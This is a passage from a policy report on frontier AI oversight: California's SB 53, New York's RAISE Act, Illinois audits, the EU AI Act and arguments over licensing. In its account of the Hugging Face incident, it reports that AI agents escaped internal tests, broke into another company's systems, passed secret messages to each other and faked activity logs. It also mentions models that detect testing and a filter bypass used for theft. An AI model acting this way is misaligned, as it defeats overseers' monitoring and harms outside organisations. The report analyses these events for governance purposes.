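The US government can step in, as it did when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market, but it lacks INPO's link between inspection and enforcement. METR's staff inside Anthropic probably know more about its models than any official does, but no reported rule requires a CAISI employee to read their findings and check that Anthropic has told the government about every serious problem. Such a rule would make the evaluators' work much harder to ignore without giving them any power of their own. It might also make Anthropic's staff less candid with the evaluators, unless the government agreed, as the NRC did, not to use the reports themselves as a basis for action.

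A more basic problem is that safety has no agreed measure. Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care because the law made members and non-members report their emissions in pounds. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. In AI, researchers have mostly scored what companies disclose or promise, and nobody has a complete count of incidents in which agents escaped control. Even with better data, the accord will be hard to evaluate because the leading American companies all joined on the same day.

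Frontier AI also changes much faster than a power station. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about 15 months, less than the usual gap between two INPO inspections of the same plant in 1991. An INPO inspector had usually seen many similar reactors and knew what a well-run one looked like, whereas an evaluator of a new frontier model often examines abilities that no earlier model had. Inspections would have to be nearly continuous and the standards constantly revised, which supports Cato's point about slow official rule-making.

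Foreign competition weakens any sanction on American AI companies. A company that delays a model might lose customers to a Chinese competitor, a risk that an American utility did not face when it shut down a reactor for repairs. An American inspection body also could not demand entry to the offices of Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. Foreign competition is a serious objection to long compulsory delays, but a much weaker one to inspection, which need not delay a release unless the inspectors find something wrong.

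## State and European laws on company safety processes

California requires large developers to publish information about their safety processes and report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. The nuclear utilities policed themselves, but a regulator could also shut down their plants. No American state has that kind of power over a frontier model. The European Commission can have a model taken off the European market, although a company does not need its approval to launch one.

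### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Eight members of Congress from California had opposed SB 1047, calling the dangers "hypothetical".

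The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework. The framework must explain the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law leaves the substance of these policies to the company. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

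The company must then follow what it wrote, which gives legal force to a document that used to be a voluntary promise. If it doesn't, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law gives no official the power to delay a release or withdraw a model.

A company can also rewrite its framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and published its reasons. The law's text does not forbid such a change. A company could apparently loosen a rule, launch a model the next day and publish the change three weeks later, though it might then violate the law's ban on misleading statements about compliance.

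The company must publish a report when it releases a model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so people outside the company may have no time to read it first. The requirements are lighter for models that stay inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

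### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

The law's first serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible because OpenAI voluntarily disclosed it.

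Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law may not require a company to report such an incident. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but three of the four kinds involve actual harm, ranging from one person's injury to a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

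Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and, according to Mission Local, faked parts of their own activity logs. METR published these findings 16 days after Snow spoke. They make the deception condition much easier to meet, but the catastrophic risk condition is still an obstacle because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

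Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation. He could ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework, and the answer would not depend on how the law defines an incident. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

SB 53 also excludes some cyberattacks, even if their damage exceeds its billion-dollar threshold. A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a gang directed a model step by step against a chain of hospitals, the attack would probably fall outside the definition. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in large part because of attackers like these.

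Whistleblower protection is similarly narrow. It applies to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers what they tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not what they tell outside evaluators. Two of the employees OpenAI fired in the autumn believed they lost their jobs over how they communicated with such evaluators, so they might have to rely on other laws.

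### The law's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. California therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned.

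California has so far relied more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that the state would have to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

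Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call the law a first step and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to get enough information about serious incidents. Two of them have since taken jobs connected to the law, one at Anthropic and the other at the Office of Emergency Services. The office's first public summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027. It will be anonymised, so readers may not learn which company was involved in each incident.

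OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would address what happened at Hugging Face. It would also cost OpenAI relatively little, since the company had already expanded such monitoring, while any rival that had not would face a new expense.

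### Auditors in California and Illinois

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws that might supply some of the missing verification. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models under the direction of a state agency, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these organizations "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported.

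The SB 813 framework is voluntary, so developers can decline an assessment. But the two laws could make the White House Accord more meaningful, because the accord calls for external auditors without setting qualifications for them. A company could choose a registered auditor, and its customers could ask why if it did not. However, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, the day after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.

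Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual audits of developers with revenue above $500 million, starting in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Most of the law applies from 1 January 2027, but Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, lists the audits and the safety framework separately from the provisions that start then. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

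The audit checks compliance once a year, not before each launch. If an auditor found in March that a company had ignored its own thresholds, the company could face a lawsuit, but the model might have been on sale since the previous summer. The audits may also disappoint, as outside certification did in the chemical industry, though Illinois has the advantage that a public official can punish violations the audit uncovers.

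### The ban that New York removed

New York's legislature originally passed a bill that could have stopped a release. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws, described critical harm as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

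Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments removed the ban and a requirement for annual independent audits from the final law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Even under the original bill, a company that thought its safeguards were good enough could have released its model without a licence, because, according to MultiState, the developer itself would have determined whether the risk was unreasonable. But a court might later have had to decide whether that judgement was honest. The possible penalties were also much higher than California's, up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company's lawyers would therefore have had good reason to ask for more testing before release.

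New York's final law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. However, Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way. If the Hugging Face attack was not reportable in California, it would not have been reportable in New York either.

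### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that threshold or the developer learns that it will.

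Since August 2025 such developers have also had to test their models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks to the EU. They must protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A code of practice describes these duties in more detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework and normally give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the European market. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

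The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or have independent experts evaluate it. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate.

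The Act calls these instructions requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may discuss its concerns with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. This process is more orderly than the one the US Commerce Department used with Claude Fable 5, and the Act gives companies procedural rights.

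This power lets the Commission stop sales, but it has limits. A company can release a model without permission, so the Commission will usually intervene afterwards. It can block the model only in the European market, and even a recall of an open-weight model would not remove copies already downloaded. It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

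As of early December, the Commission had held these powers for only four months and was not publicly known to have used them to force an evaluation of a model, restrict a model or fine a developer. The prospect of a large fine may still have made some companies more careful, or led them to launch later in Europe than elsewhere, but there is no public evidence of either.

### A launch in January 2027

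Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company that delayed its model Heron, has built a closed successor, Heron 2. In December 2026 its tests show that Heron 2 can break into well-defended networks by itself. Alder plans to let ten banks use the model from 11 January and everyone else from 25 January. It earns more than $500 million a year, trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, and does business in all three states and the EU.

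| Law | Before launch | At launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; send summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a report with risk assessments | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework | Publish a similar report | Report critical incidents within 72 hours |
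| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework probably due only from 2028 | Probably publish a similar report | Report critical incidents; annual audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; test the model and reduce systemic risks | Give the AI Office a model report, if Alder signed the code | Report serious incidents; the Commission may evaluate, restrict or fine |

The report California requires is due on 11 January, not 25 January. Under SB 53, sharing a model with outsiders is not deployment if the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it, but the banks would be using Heron 2 to defend their own networks, so giving them access counts as deployment. Alder does not have to wait for a reply from any authority before either date.

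Suppose that Alder's framework reserves models with this ability for vetted security firms, and the chief executive launches to the public anyway. California's Attorney General could sue Alder for breaching its framework, but Heron 2 would already be on sale. If the framework says only that Alder "may consider" restricting such models, the launch probably would not breach it. Under SB 53, a careful company's clear promise is therefore easier to enforce than a careless company's vague one, which may tempt lawyers to write vaguer promises.

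In February a criminal gets around the model's filter and directs it to steal $200 million from several hospitals. Nobody is hurt. Alder would probably not have to report the theft to any of the three states. The European Commission could demand access to Heron 2, test it and require Alder to withdraw it from Europe. American customers would keep access unless Alder decided to withdraw it there too or the federal government found another legal way to restrict it, such as export controls.

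### Proposals for mandatory federal testing

The voluntary federal framework does not fill this gap. On 4 August, five Democratic senators urged Trump to work with Congress on a testing law. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

A company can favour mandatory rules without favouring a government power to block its launches, and the proposals in Congress differ on that power. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence, because developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations after a review of up to 60 days. If the NSA found that Heron 2 could defeat its own filter, the agency could in effect make Alder repair the filter before launch. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill that would give oversight to civilian officials.

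Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047. He wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the Hugging Face attack. Such regulation would apply to models before their developers consider releasing them, but it would also involve officials in companies' daily research decisions. All of these ideas were still proposals in early December.

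### Whether Washington should override the states

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It relies on lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. As an executive order, it can put pressure on states but cannot repeal their laws. New York enacted the first version of the RAISE Act soon afterwards. SB 53 does not apply where a federal law pre-empts it, and Congress could pass such a law.

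The argument for a single national rule is that a company should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. So far the burden is smaller than this suggests, because a company can probably use much of the same paperwork for California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two and bars local governments from adding their own AI rules. But from January a developer will have 15 days to report an incident in California and only 72 hours to report the same incident in New York, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

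Wiener called it "absurd" that Washington was declining to regulate AI while telling the states not to regulate it either. But he also said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). OpenAI has also described the state laws as a possible foundation for a national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees, and quotes Newsom himself as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

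Illinois could keep its audits if Congress copied SB 53 and let states add to it. If Congress instead barred stricter state laws, developers would face the same weak duties they now have in California, and the country would lose its only compulsory audits.

### The arguments over licensing

Under a licensing system, a company would need an official's permission before releasing a model. Opponents worry first that the delay would keep the model from defenders as well as attackers, and that customers might meanwhile choose a Chinese open-weight model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology and that mandatory transparency is the right place to start.

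Supporters of licensing can answer that a deadline limits the delay. Under Gottheimer's bill, a company would not have to follow the NSA's recommendations if the agency missed its deadline. Companies have also delayed public release without a law requiring it, by 13 days for GPT-5.6 and nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. A 30-day review of a handful of models a year would not obviously cripple the industry, though a 60-day review might hurt a company only a few months ahead of its rivals.

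The objection that large companies will capture the regulator is harder to answer. They can afford the lawyers and test reports that a licence requires, and they can influence how officials write the rules. OpenAI may sincerely support stricter law, but it could also benefit if the rules kept competitors out. The usual response is to exempt smaller developers, and California exempts them from its heavier duties. This protects competition but reduces safety somewhat, since the legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks.

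An exemption does not stop officials from becoming too close to the companies they regulate. People who understand frontier models often move between companies, government and research groups, as several contributors to the Carnegie report have done. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help outsiders notice favouritism. It would also have been useful in the case of Claude Fable 5, when some observers suspected the government of using its power to punish a company it disliked.

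The objection about weak tests is that they might make a licence ineffective. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, testers may have only days, and experts can disagree about whether the same jailbreak matters. A licence based on such tests could give customers false confidence. A deadline just before launch also encourages companies to rush their assessments, which is why METR and other evaluators prefer periodic reports, according to Arnold and Llerena. A licence to release a model also would not have covered the internal tests from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

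Companies already rely on these same tests when they decide to launch a model. If the evidence is too poor for a government to approve a model, it is also a poor basis for a company's assurance that the model is safe. The weakness of the tests is a stronger objection to requiring every model to pass them than to a power to hold back a particular model for a limited time when testers have found a specific and serious fault. A demonstrated way around a filter is good evidence of a fault, even if a clean result would prove little.
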